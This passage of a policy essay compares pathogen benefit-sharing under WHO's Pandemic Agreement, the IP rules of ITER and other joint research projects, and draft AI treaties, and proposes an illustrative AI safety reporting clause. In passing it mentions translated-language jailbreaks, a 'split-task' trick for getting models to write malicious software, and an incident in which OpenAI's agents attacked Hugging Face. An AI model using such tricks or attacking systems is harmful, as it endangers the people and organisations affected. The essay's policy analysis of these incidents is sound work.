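Under Article 11 of the agreement that WHO (2025) adopted, governments are to promote the transfer of technology and know-how "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". During a pandemic emergency, they are to "encourage" manufacturers to share information about production. A company can therefore refuse, as Moderna did. Third World Network, a campaign group that supports developing countries' demands, complains that the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments outside the unfinished annex.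 The drug industry's international federation was more content, and its head, David Reddy, called the agreement "a starting point" in Dawn (2025).

Governments have more influence over companies when they fund the research. Article 9 requires each country to develop policies on the conditions it attaches to public research money, especially for private companies. The text lists licences for manufacturers in developing countries and access to technology as possible conditions. WHO's members left each government to choose the conditions, but a company that takes the money would have to accept them.

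Article 12 contains the main bargain. It creates a system for sharing both pathogens and their sequences, which closes the gap in the influenza framework. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it is producing for that disease. It must donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Manufacturers would make these commitments in binding contracts with WHO.

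This requires more of a vaccine maker than the influenza framework does, since the maker can't choose to provide licences or antivirals instead of doses. But the agreement doesn't define a participating manufacturer, and a company that could get the sequence without participating would owe nothing. The negotiators left the definition, the contracts and the list of pathogens to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

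### Contracts, anonymous users and guaranteed benefits

The negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). In July they were considering two rival plans: the African countries' "federated" model and the European Union's "hybrid" model, which other developed countries supported (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, 2026).

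| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data are | On national or regional servers, and users run their analysis there | On several databases, which can include open ones |
| Who may use the data | Registered users who have accepted the terms | Different rules for different kinds of user |
| What a manufacturer owes | 10% of its products as a donation and 10% at cost, under a contract signed before it gets access | Binding duties that depend on the kind of user and on whether there is an emergency |
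| Sharing outside the system | Not allowed | Allowed, on terms the two sides agree |

Developing countries object most to anonymous access. If anyone can download a sequence without giving a name, nobody can prove later that a company used it, and the company has no reason to sign a contract. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes their fear that they will have to share data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. *The Federated Model* (2026), the African countries' paper, proposes attaching a permanent identifier to each pathogen so that the benefits owed could follow it "all the way to the product". The African countries also want the annex to cover products derived from shared sequences, and patents on them, so that a company can't escape its obligations by modifying what it received.

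Supporters of open data answer that scientists already use many databases and that barriers cause delays in an outbreak. GenBank, a large American database, lets anyone download sequences without registering. In *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention argues that a hybrid model best reflects this reality and could bring more benefits, provided that companies' obligations are enforceable and identifiers make the data traceable.

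The African plan addresses the worry about speed by citing a European genomic data project that links 22 countries in a similar way and can answer queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That would be quick enough for many questions about how a virus is changing, but the approach may not suit a vaccine designer, who needs the sequence itself. Under the plan, only results would leave the country's servers, so giving the designer what they need would mean treating part of the sequence as a result, which someone could then copy.

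Withholding a pathogen also works only while nobody else has it. During the 2016 Zika outbreak, Brazil's laws on biological resources held up foreign access to its samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* explains that negotiating access became unnecessary once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could easily collect it. In the current talks, Pakistan rejected the conclusion that countries should therefore stop asking for terms. It said that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

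The countries also disagree about when benefits should begin. Article 12 sets a percentage only for a pandemic emergency, but a country that detects a virus wants help while the outbreak is still local. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a delegate from a developing country who refused to accept any duty to share pathogens while rich countries rejected benefits at earlier stages. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network and based his account on what delegates told the organization.

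On the other side, many countries, most of them rich, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government could find a dangerous virus and keep quiet on the grounds that it poses no active risk. Other governments want to assess the risk first, because the new viruses their scientists find in animals in remote areas may not have infected anyone. AI incident laws leave a similar gap for flaws that haven't hurt anyone yet.

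Promising governments a share of vaccines, however large, would not remove all their reasons to stay silent about an outbreak. *Data, disease and diplomacy* mentions the economic damage to a country that reports a new outbreak and the shame of seeming to have caused a pandemic. After South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days.

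Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, proposes separating data sharing from benefit sharing. Governments would share pathogen data widely and without conditions, but they would bar a company from selling pandemic products unless it had a binding agreement with WHO on access to them. The company would owe the same benefits wherever it got the sequence, so it couldn't avoid them by using an open database. The plan depends on whether countries with large markets would refuse a vaccine during a pandemic because its maker hadn't signed. They might not, although most companies would probably sign in advance to avoid the risk.

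### Why nobody can sign the agreement yet

Under Article 31, countries can sign the Pandemic Agreement only after WHO's members have adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law.

The arrangement protects the countries that supply pathogens, because rich countries would have less reason to make concessions on benefits if the rest of the agreement were already in force. It also allows a dispute over databases to hold up largely unrelated parts of the agreement, such as stronger national surveillance and the publication of clinical trial results.

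The negotiators met for the ninth time from 2 to 13 November 2026 and again did not finish. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, warned that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that provide samples. At the end, WHO's members reported significant progress on both access and benefits. They will meet again in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as their new target, and ratification would take longer still.

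### What could countries without a frontier developer offer?

A country where a new virus appears has something that vaccine makers need. In AI, a frontier developer already has its own model and usually knows more about it than any government does, so countries without such a company have a weaker bargaining position. They can still supply some findings that developers lack.

One thing a country can offer in return is knowledge of how models behave in languages that developers rarely test. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu, though it refused the same requests in English. Testers who speak the language can find such flaws and, just as important, judge whether a fix works. The international network has made a small start with a test in ten languages.

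Victims of an incident also have their own evidence, as Hugging Face did after the attack by OpenAI's agents. Any country whose hospitals, banks or power companies use foreign models could collect records from the systems an incident affected, along with reports of smaller failures that the developer never hears about.

These findings give countries different amounts of leverage. Once a government tells a developer that Zulu prompts get past the developer's safeguards, the developer can check this itself and doesn't need to give anything in return. A full set of logs from a hacked ministry is harder to replace, as Indonesia's virus samples were. But a government that withheld either would leave its own people exposed to a flaw that only the developer can fix.

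The record on medicines suggests what these countries could realistically ask for. Companies agreed to supply doses and money under the influenza framework, and they mostly refused when WHO asked for vaccine know-how. A dose reveals little about how to make it. The closest equivalents in AI are benefits that a developer can deliver without handing over its weights or training recipe:

- warnings and corrected models at the same time as customers in the developer's home country get them
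- safety tests in the country's main languages before release
- free access to models for the country's own testers, with training and software
- safeguards that run on the developer's computers, such as a monitor that would catch the split-task trick for a country's public services
- yearly payments towards a shared system for collecting incident reports

The last of these is modeled on the contributions that vaccine makers pay toward the influenza network. Most of these countries don't train frontier models, so training methods would be less useful to them, although a country that hosts open-weight models might need a training method to repair those models.

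Countries that buy AI products could also attach conditions to sales, as Knowledge Ecology International proposes for vaccines. Sales conditions suit AI better than charging for access to findings, because they don't depend on proving who found a flaw or which developer used the report. India or Brazil could try setting them alone. Smaller countries would have to act together, as the African countries have done at WHO, because a developer could leave a small market.

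If countries withheld AI safety warnings until they got something in return, they would repeat the most dangerous part of Indonesia's strategy. A new influenza virus takes weeks or months to spread around the world, but an attacker can use a published trick against a model in every country on the same day. Under Fidler's distinction, governments could immediately exchange what they need to assess a risk and bargain separately over mitigations and money. If an AI treaty copied Article 31 instead, warnings would be delayed until everyone had agreed on the benefits.

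## Who owns the results of joint research?

Governments could also produce safety findings together, instead of bargaining over findings that somebody already owns. They would have to agree on ownership before starting, because once the research succeeds, every partner has a reason to claim the valuable parts.

Lawyers call rights to the intellectual property that partners bring to a joint project background rights, and rights to what the project creates foreground rights. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory build a monitor that catches the split-task trick. The Americans contribute a program for recognising malicious code, which they wrote two years earlier, and the Chinese contribute a collection of attacks. The program and the collection are background, and the finished monitor is foreground. If the monitor can't run without the American program, a share in the monitor is worth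 little to the Chinese laboratory unless it also has permission to use the program.

### ITER: the maker owns, the members may use

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, so the project already brings together countries that distrust each other. Members contribute mostly components instead of cash, and they buy many of these from private companies, so the reactor incorporates those companies' know-how.

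ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), has an annex on intellectual property. Background property is whatever someone acquired or developed before the treaty took effect or outside its scope. The annex calls foreground property "generated" property.

Whoever makes an invention owns it. A company that invents something while building a part for ITER can hold the rights in every country, unless its own country's law gives them to the government. The ITER organisation owns what its staff invent, including staff on loan from members. If several partners create something whose parts can't be separated, they own it together and must agree on how to use it.

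Owners must then let the other members use new results, on terms that depend on the purpose:

- **Publicly funded fusion research:** Every member and the ITER organisation get a free licence that the owner can't revoke. Members can extend it to researchers in their own territory.
- **Commercial fusion:** The owner must offer the other members a licence on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else.
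- **Anything else:** The annex only encourages owners to make deals.

These duties are the same for every member, however much it invents, so a member that invents more than the rest gives away more than it gets back, like the leading developer in the example with five companies. It also can't easily leave, because no member may withdraw during the first ten years and the EU, as host, may not withdraw at all. Licences already granted stay in force after a member withdraws.

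Permission to use an invention is of little help without instructions, as the vaccine makers found, so ITER's members must promptly tell each other about new intellectual property and provide details. The organisation must also publish its scientific results, after a reasonable delay so that inventors can apply for patents. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database in which contractors and members' agencies declare their background intellectual property and new inventions, so that others know what they can ask for.

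### What happens to a supplier's secrets

Companies that supply ITER keep their background rights. If a part contains a patented invention that others need to build, run or repair the reactor, the supplier's government must ensure that all members get a free licence for public research. Trade secrets have more protection because only the ITER organisation gets a free licence to them, which it may use to build, operate, maintain and repair its own facilities.

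The supplier's side must mark the information as confidential and send it under a confidentiality arrangement. If the ITER organisation misuses the information, it must pay for the damage. This protects a company better than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because the organisation that employs the convention's inspectors isn't liable for leaks by its staff.

Another member that wants the same secret for its own research program gets a weaker promise. The supplier's side must make its best efforts to sell that member either a licence or the finished component. A company can therefore supply the component without revealing the secret, much as an AI developer could run a safeguard on its own computers for a foreign customer.

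Under the annex, the ITER organisation, which operates the reactor, may use a supplier's secrets where regulators require this for safety. The list of reasons for which other members can seek those secrets is similar but omits safety. A country that wanted to build a safe reactor of its own would have to rely on one of the other reasons. An AI agreement with the same wording would give a joint laboratory access to a company's secret mitigation, but might not give access to developers in other countries, who also need it.

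The ITER treaty binds governments, which pass its terms on to companies through contracts. Under standard terms from Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, a contractor must give ITER and its members access on request to its background intellectual property (what it developed before or outside the contract), as the treaty's annex requires. Companies accept this because they want the work. Frontier AI developers don't need a government contract to sell their models, so a joint AI project would have to offer them something else, such as money or computing power.

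It is hard to say how well these rules would work under commercial pressure. Nobody sells fusion power yet, so a company seldom loses customers by licensing a fusion invention to a rival country. AI developers could lose customers, because they would be licensing methods used in products they already sell.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

The US-China Clean Energy Research Center worked on technologies much closer to commercial use. The two governments founded it in 2009, and its research ran in two phases from 2011 to 2020. Universities, government laboratories and companies from both countries formed consortia on clean coal, clean vehicles and energy-efficient buildings, and later added water and trucks. The center had no building of its own. Each government funded its own country's participants, and American companies covered part of the cost.

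An annex to the founding agreement set out the principles on intellectual property. Each consortium had to agree on a technology management plan before its projects could begin. The two governments formally endorsed these plans, as in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* for the water consortium.

The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016) explains how the plans divided the rights. Owners of background intellectual property kept it and didn't have to license it to anyone. An invention made during a project normally belonged to the inventor's employer. If inventors from both countries made it together in a jointly funded project, their employers owned it jointly. Each employer could exploit the invention in its own country, but the two had to agree on the rights everywhere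 else.

Participants also had some right to use inventions they didn't own. In jointly funded projects, participants from both countries could get a non-exclusive licence, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Intellectual Property*. In other projects, participants from the other country could get a licence for research, but this right didn't cover trade secrets.

Dividing rights by country makes sense for a building material, which a local factory can make for local builders. It suits AI less well, because a developer can sell one model over the internet to customers in a hundred countries.

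A partner that improved another's background intellectual property owned the improvement unless the two had agreed otherwise. A competitor could therefore end up owning the better version of a mitigation that a developer had shared with a project. American patent officials also saw a possible conflict over improvements between Chinese law and the science agreement on which the annex was based. The Department of Energy said it had dealt with differences between the two countries' laws when it drafted the annex.

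### Did the partners work together?

Companies mostly kept their valuable technology out of joint US-China projects. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* found that American participants had shared their existing intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects during the first five years. Several of the companies that auditors interviewed thought it risky to share with any potential competitor, Chinese or not. Three of the seven also worried about China specifically, for example that its courts wouldn't reliably protect them.

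Better rules would probably have made little difference. Eight of the twelve organisations that discussed the matter with GAO called the management plan helpful, and nine thought there was nothing more the Department of Energy could or should do about the risks. One American company wanted to license its technology to several Chinese firms, and the plan helped it when a prospective partner insisted on an exclusive licence. *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014) also found that the plans had eased many participants' concerns, though few participants had tested whether the plans could be enforced, and that work involving both countries had produced "minimal IP".

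By the end of 2015 the center counted 26 patent applications and 15 new products, but those totals don't separate joint inventions from work that one side did alone. A World Resources Institute evaluation of the coal consortium found joint articles and conference papers as well as patents and products, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S.-China Clean Coal Work Promising, Can Improve, WRI Says*. The evaluation recommended involving companies more at every stage.

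The clearest benefits came from pooling measurements. Testing a battery over its full life can take months or years, and the vehicle researchers saved months by sharing their data. The coal researchers used data on capturing carbon dioxide at a Chinese power plant to model the same process at an American one. They found that the process could cost significantly less than anyone had estimated.

AI laboratories could pool test results in the same way without exchanging training methods. The record is less encouraging for mitigations, which often depend on background, the intellectual property a developer owned before the project. The figure of 3 in 80 may exaggerate the problem, because some projects didn't need any background, and officials thought research could be worthwhile without it. But GAO expected background to matter more as projects moved closer to the market, when companies have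 also invested more and so have more to lose.

### Does the US-China science agreement cover AI?

The center was based on the US-China Science and Technology Agreement of 1979, the general agreement for joint research between the two governments. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the 1979 agreement with breakthroughs in health, environmental technology and palaeontology. In the 1990s, for instance, American and Chinese health agencies ran a large study in China that showed that folic acid prevents spina bifida and similar birth defects.

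By the time the agreement came up for renewal in 2023, many American politicians thought China was getting more out of it than the United States was. A group of Republicans in Congress urged the State Department to let it lapse, arguing that joint research could help China's military. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* attributes the wider decline in joint research partly to American fears of intellectual property theft and industrial espionage. Another complaint was the lack of reciprocity, since American researchers had trouble getting data from China while much American data was open to everyone.

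The Biden administration extended the agreement by six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, according to Han and Razdan of the *South China Morning Post*. It then lapsed until 13 December 2024, when the two governments signed a renewal. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, reports that the new term is five years, backdated to 27 August 2024.

The renewed agreement is narrower. A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that it covers only "government-to-government cooperation in basic research", and gave earthquake data as an example. According to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, the department said the text keeps its intellectual property protections and strengthens the provisions on "transparency and data reciprocity".

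*US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the agreement explicitly excludes work related to developing "critical and emerging technologies". Whether that rules out AI depends on which technologies count. *Beijing Review* lists AI among them. The State Department's published statements don't name AI, but the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, last updated in February 2024, includes both AI and technologies for improving AI safety. An American agency that wanted to develop a mitigation with Chinese partners would therefore have a weak case. It might argue that comparing test results isn't "developing" a technology, but it would have to persuade its own government first, because American officials must now approve technological collaboration in advance.

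The point about advance approval comes from China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), which also criticises the agreement for leaving private companies unprotected. Private companies hold most safety findings, so joint safety research would almost certainly need its own agreement, as the planned incident channel did.

### Publishing the genome every day

The leaders of the Human Genome Project avoided most arguments over ownership by giving the results away. Publicly funded laboratories in six countries worked together from 1990 to 2003 to read the sequence of human DNA. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, they agreed to release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours, and to publish finished sequences immediately. These rules, known as the Bermuda Principles, were meant to put the whole sequence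 in the public domain, where anyone could use it for research or business.

Releasing data within a day left laboratories little time to patent a sequence before publishing it. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) argues that daily release also had practical purposes, because laboratories that could see each other's data could check quality and avoid duplicating work. According to the paper, the rules spread through funding. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for about 90% of the sequencing, and Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their conflicting research data policies if they wanted to stay in the project.

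Two funders who agreed could set the terms for everyone without a treaty. AI safety research lacks this advantage as long as private companies pay for most of it.

In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company that planned to sequence the genome faster than the public project and sell access to the data. Celera could download the public data each day and combine them with its own, but the public laboratories couldn't use Celera's. The two sides discussed working together, but talks broke down in early 2000, largely because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights over the combined data for longer than the public side would accept. The two sides published separate drafts of the genome in February 2001.

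Celera protected its sequence mainly through contracts. Academics could see the data for free if they didn't redistribute it or use it commercially, and companies had to pay. This protection ended for each gene when the public project sequenced and published that gene, and by 2003 it had ended for all of them.

### What two years of exclusivity cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured how intellectual property affected later research on genes. She compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that were already public. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a trait or disease and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

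By 2009 about 3% of Celera's genes were used in a test, compared with about 5% of the genes that had become public in 2001. But the public laboratories may have sequenced the medically promising genes first, leaving Celera with genes that would have attracted less research anyway. Williams used several methods to deal with this:

- She compared genes that scientists had studied to a similar extent before 2001 and that lay in similar parts of the genome.
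- She followed the same genes over time, to see whether research increased once they became public.
- She compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that had to wait until 2003.

Across these methods, Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. The gap remained years after the rights expired, perhaps because scientists had already built their work around other genes.

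She compares what happened with a world in which the same genes had been public from the start. This doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, since the competition also pushed the public project to finish sooner. A company that expected no exclusive rights might never have competed.

Patents seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents had no significant effect on later research. One likely reason is that patents are public, whereas Celera restricted access to the information. If AI is similar, whether other researchers can read how a mitigation works matters more than who owns it.

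The Bermuda Principles would be easiest to apply to publicly funded safety findings that don't help attackers. Gene sequences rarely pose that danger, but checking a safety finding for it might take longer than the principles' one-day target for release.

### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

Several researchers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review three proposals for a laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop models above a certain threshold:

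- Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models that take more than 10^23 computing operations to train, and would also do safety research.
- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium would have a threshold of 10^24 operations.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues' international joint laboratory would develop models that exceed a "tolerable" level of risk.

Scholefield and colleagues compare the laboratories by threshold and purpose, and none of the three descriptions includes a rule on who would own the results. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) come closest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, where they propose that member states share the consortium's benefits equitably. A member could take equitable sharing to mean the right to use a training method in its own industry, or just access to the finished model.

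A monopoly on training large models would make part of the question less important, because no company could use the laboratory's methods to build a competing model. But the methods may also be useful in smaller models, which companies could still sell, so members would have to decide who may use the methods and whether to charge for them.

Background rights would be much harder to settle. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed Bilge's threshold in 2020, and frontier models have since far exceeded the consortium's threshold. Unless the laboratory started from scratch, it would need the developers' weights, data and training recipes, and under the reasoning in *Monsanto* the US government might have to pay for them.

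A laboratory that only did safety research would need much less from companies. Its members could combine parts of the earlier arrangements, depending on what they wanted to share:

| What partners share | Most suitable precedent | What would have to change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and general test standards | Bermuda Principles: publish immediately | Someone checks first for details that help attackers |
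| Measurements from companies' own products | Clean Energy Research Center: pool the data, keep the technology | Companies limit the number of transcripts, to prevent distillation |
| Mitigations that the laboratory creates | ITER: the laboratory owns them and every member may use them | Free use extends to commercial models |
| Secret know-how that companies contribute | ITER: only the laboratory may use it, and it pays for misuse | Companies get funding or another benefit in return |

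The 1979 science agreement is not a model for any of these, because its current version doesn't cover private companies and probably doesn't cover AI.

It would be simpler for the laboratory to own its mitigations than for member governments to own them jointly. Knowledge Transfer Ireland's *KTI Practical Guide to Joint Ownership Management Agreement* advises research partners to avoid joint ownership in most cases because it is complicated to manage, and that advice is for partners who trust each other. If the United States and China each had to approve every licence, either could block a mitigation that a third country needed.

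ITER's distinction between research and commercial use would cause problems for AI safety, though. Fusion researchers can learn a lot from an invention without selling electricity, but a mitigation doesn't protect the public until developers put it into the models that people use. If developers had to negotiate a commercial licence first, some would adopt the mitigation late or not at all. Members could afford to waive the licence fee if they had already paid for the research.

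Export controls would be a bigger obstacle than the fee. ITER's treaty doesn't require any member to transfer technology in breach of its own export laws. Fusion partners can probably accept that exception, since most of them want the same reactor to work. In AI, where the United States restricts exports to China, the same exception would let a government withhold almost any mitigation that reveals how to train a better model.

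## What could an AI safety treaty require?

Researchers have published draft AI treaties that would require governments and companies to report dangers to one another. The most detailed drafts are mainly meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so they contain more about chips and training limits than about company secrets.

### What the published drafts require

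Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a ban on models that take more than 10^24 operations to train. Article VIII would create a hotline between national leaders and require states to report evidence of dangerous AI development, "insights about dangerous capabilities", suspected violations and any other threat to global security. Developers would have to share the same kinds of information through a channel that each government sets up. The duty would apply even if nobody had been hurt, so it could cover the split-task flaw if the malicious software were dangerous enough.

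That is broader than the reporting duties in Europe, California and New York, but Miotti's draft sets no deadline for reports and has no rule on confidentiality or intellectual property. A developer wouldn't know which foreign officials could read its report, or whether they could pass it to a competitor. Article VIII doesn't mention mitigations. Under Article VII, states are to work towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world, but governments could disagree about whether this obliges them to license mitigations or to sell chatbots at low prices.

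*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an international agency to monitor chips and enforce limits on training. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

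The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty protects secrets in general terms. *Article X* requires the agency to take precautions with "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets", and the agency's inspectors may share only information relevant to the treaty. Under *Article XIII*, the agency can test models and give governments a summary of the results, but a government gets no access to another country's model unless the owner agrees. However, Article X voids any non-disclosure agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation or a serious risk of human extinction.

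Article X makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity but sets no penalty for leaking a company's secrets. It also doesn't specify how a company claims confidentiality or how long the protection lasts. Sharing safety findings is largely optional, since Article III lists information sharing among the activities that members may choose to fund. Article VIII forbids members to share research that the treaty bans, and Article IX requires a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. If a developer accidentally discovered a safety technique that also made models more capable, the developer might have to report it to the authorities and tell nobody else.

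*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It requires developers to reveal far more. Before a training run of more than 10^22 operations, a country must give a joint technical body access to all the training code and data. The body's staff examine them under supervision, a log records who has seen what, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. According to the notes on the draft, these restrictions protect trade secrets, among other things. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.

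The Institute's draft would therefore give inspectors access to the training recipe, which companies can keep secret under the chemical treaties' equivalent rules. Its controls can stop an inspector from copying a file but not from remembering an idea. That risk may be acceptable under a ban on frontier training, because a company that learned a rival's recipe couldn't legally use it to train a frontier model. A treaty that leaves companies free to compete would have to protect secrets better.

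Governments have so far signed something much weaker than a treaty. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November 2026. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. They also saw value in sharing timely information on serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include flaws that haven't hurt anyone yet.

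The Paris Declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive", and it goes no further than exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments did not, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes a bill by Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley that would direct the State Department to negotiate a binding agreement with China on AI safeguards, including incident reporting. The bill would bar participating experts from sharing proprietary intellectual property, information that could support distillation, or sensitive cybersecurity information. Under those limits, they could share most summary test results but not bulk transcripts or secret training methods. They might also be unable to share the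 split-task warning, because it describes a way to get a model to write malicious software.

### An illustrative clause

None of these texts combines a duty to report with rules on ownership, payment and leaks. The clause below illustrates how a treaty could combine them. It borrows from the treaties and laws on chemicals, medicines, influenza and fusion, and its numbers are guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

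1. A finding is critical if it gives reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system could seriously harm people in more than one country, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. A mitigation for such a risk is critical too. An annex lists examples, and members update it every year.
2. Before joining, each country passes a law that makes frontier developers report critical findings to its AI safety institute if they train or sell models there. The law also lets the institute demand the evidence.
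3. Developers send a warning within 3 days, a summary of the evidence within 15, and the test method and any mitigation within 30. Institutes forward warnings to all other members within a day.
4. Nobody may treat the following as commercially confidential: the nature and severity of the risk, the released models and common methods it affects, summary test results, precautions that users can take, and whether a fix exists.
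5. A developer may claim confidentiality for anything else if it explains, passage by passage, how disclosure would help a competitor. The institute decides within 30 days, and an independent panel hears appeals. Claims expire after two years unless the developer justifies a renewal.
6. Confidential material goes only to named staff at institutes that have shown they can protect it. They may use it to test models, warn people and fix flaws, and for nothing else.
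7. Within 60 days, a developer offers a licence for its mitigation to others whose models have the flaw. The licence is free if the mitigation works from outside the model, and fairly priced if it reveals a training method. A panel sets the price if the companies can't agree, and use can begin before it decides.
8. An institute may delay publication of details that would help attackers for 90 days, and may renew the delay while the danger lasts. It may not use the delay to keep a warning from other institutes or from developers who need to fix their models.
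9. A government that leaks a secret compensates the owner and loses access to confidential material until it has fixed the cause. A developer that withholds a finding pays a fine. A country that doesn't enforce these rules loses confidential material and licences but still receives warnings.

The effect of the other rules depends on how the treaty defines a critical finding. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan expects the United States and China to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A definition limited to such incidents would leave out every flaw that a developer finds before it causes harm. But if the definition covered every flaw, institutes would receive more reports than they could read. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier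 AI*, OpenAI has suggested common severity levels and reporting thresholds, which negotiators could put in the annex.

Countries should pass national reporting laws before they join the treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would both first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. A House draft from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. For the United States to join, Congress would have to extend that requirement to unexploited flaws and let officials send the reports abroad.

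A warning can be incomplete, so three days should be enough to send one. OpenAI took four weeks with the Medicare breach. The longer limits for test methods and mitigations give the developer time to justify its secrecy claims properly. The developer should still be able to patent a mitigation after sending it to an institute, because the institute receives it in confidence.

The list of open items is modeled on the Rotterdam Convention, and the test for secrecy claims is modeled on the one used by the EU's Court of Justice. Secrecy claims expire after two years because the ten years allowed under American chemical law would be too long for AI.

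Some of the protected channel's work could be done without handing over documents. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Each would have queried the other's models through an API, an interface that gives answers without revealing the weights, and neither would have kept the data. The companies "nearly agreed" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*), so nobody knows how well the agreement would have worked. An institute could use the same method to confirm a flaw in a foreign model and keep only the test score.

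Countries whose institutes don't qualify to receive confidential material would get warnings and summaries but couldn't check them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries jointly build testing platforms and a library of risk assessment tools for regulators that lack their own. If the treaty funded such a platform, these countries could at least test the released models that their hospitals and banks use.

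*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give a company little competitive edge, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This is a good argument for free licences on mitigations such as a monitor that reads a user's requests together. It doesn't apply to a training method that also improves the product, so its owner should be paid for a licence.

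The 90-day delay comes from software security, where Google's Project Zero team, for example, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The institute decides on the delay so that a developer can't keep a commercial secret by calling it dangerous.

### Does the clause fit TRIPS and property law?

Most of the clause raises few problems under the WTO's intellectual property agreement or American property law. The licences raise the most.

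| Part of the clause | TRIPS | American property law |
|---|---|---|
| Critical findings, national laws and deadlines | No clear conflict, because Article 39 is about dishonest commercial practices and not a state's demand for information | Safest if the law takes effect before developers submit findings and gives them something in return |
| Items never confidential | Probably allowed if a public law announces them, though untested | Lost sales are not a taking; publishing a valuable secret could be, if the government had promised to keep it |
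| Claims that expire | Arguable, since Article 39 sets no time limit on secrecy | Probably safe for new findings if the law announces the limit first |
| Protected channel | Fits Article 39, because information shared under binding limits stays secret | Probably no taking unless a recipient leaks or misuses the secret |
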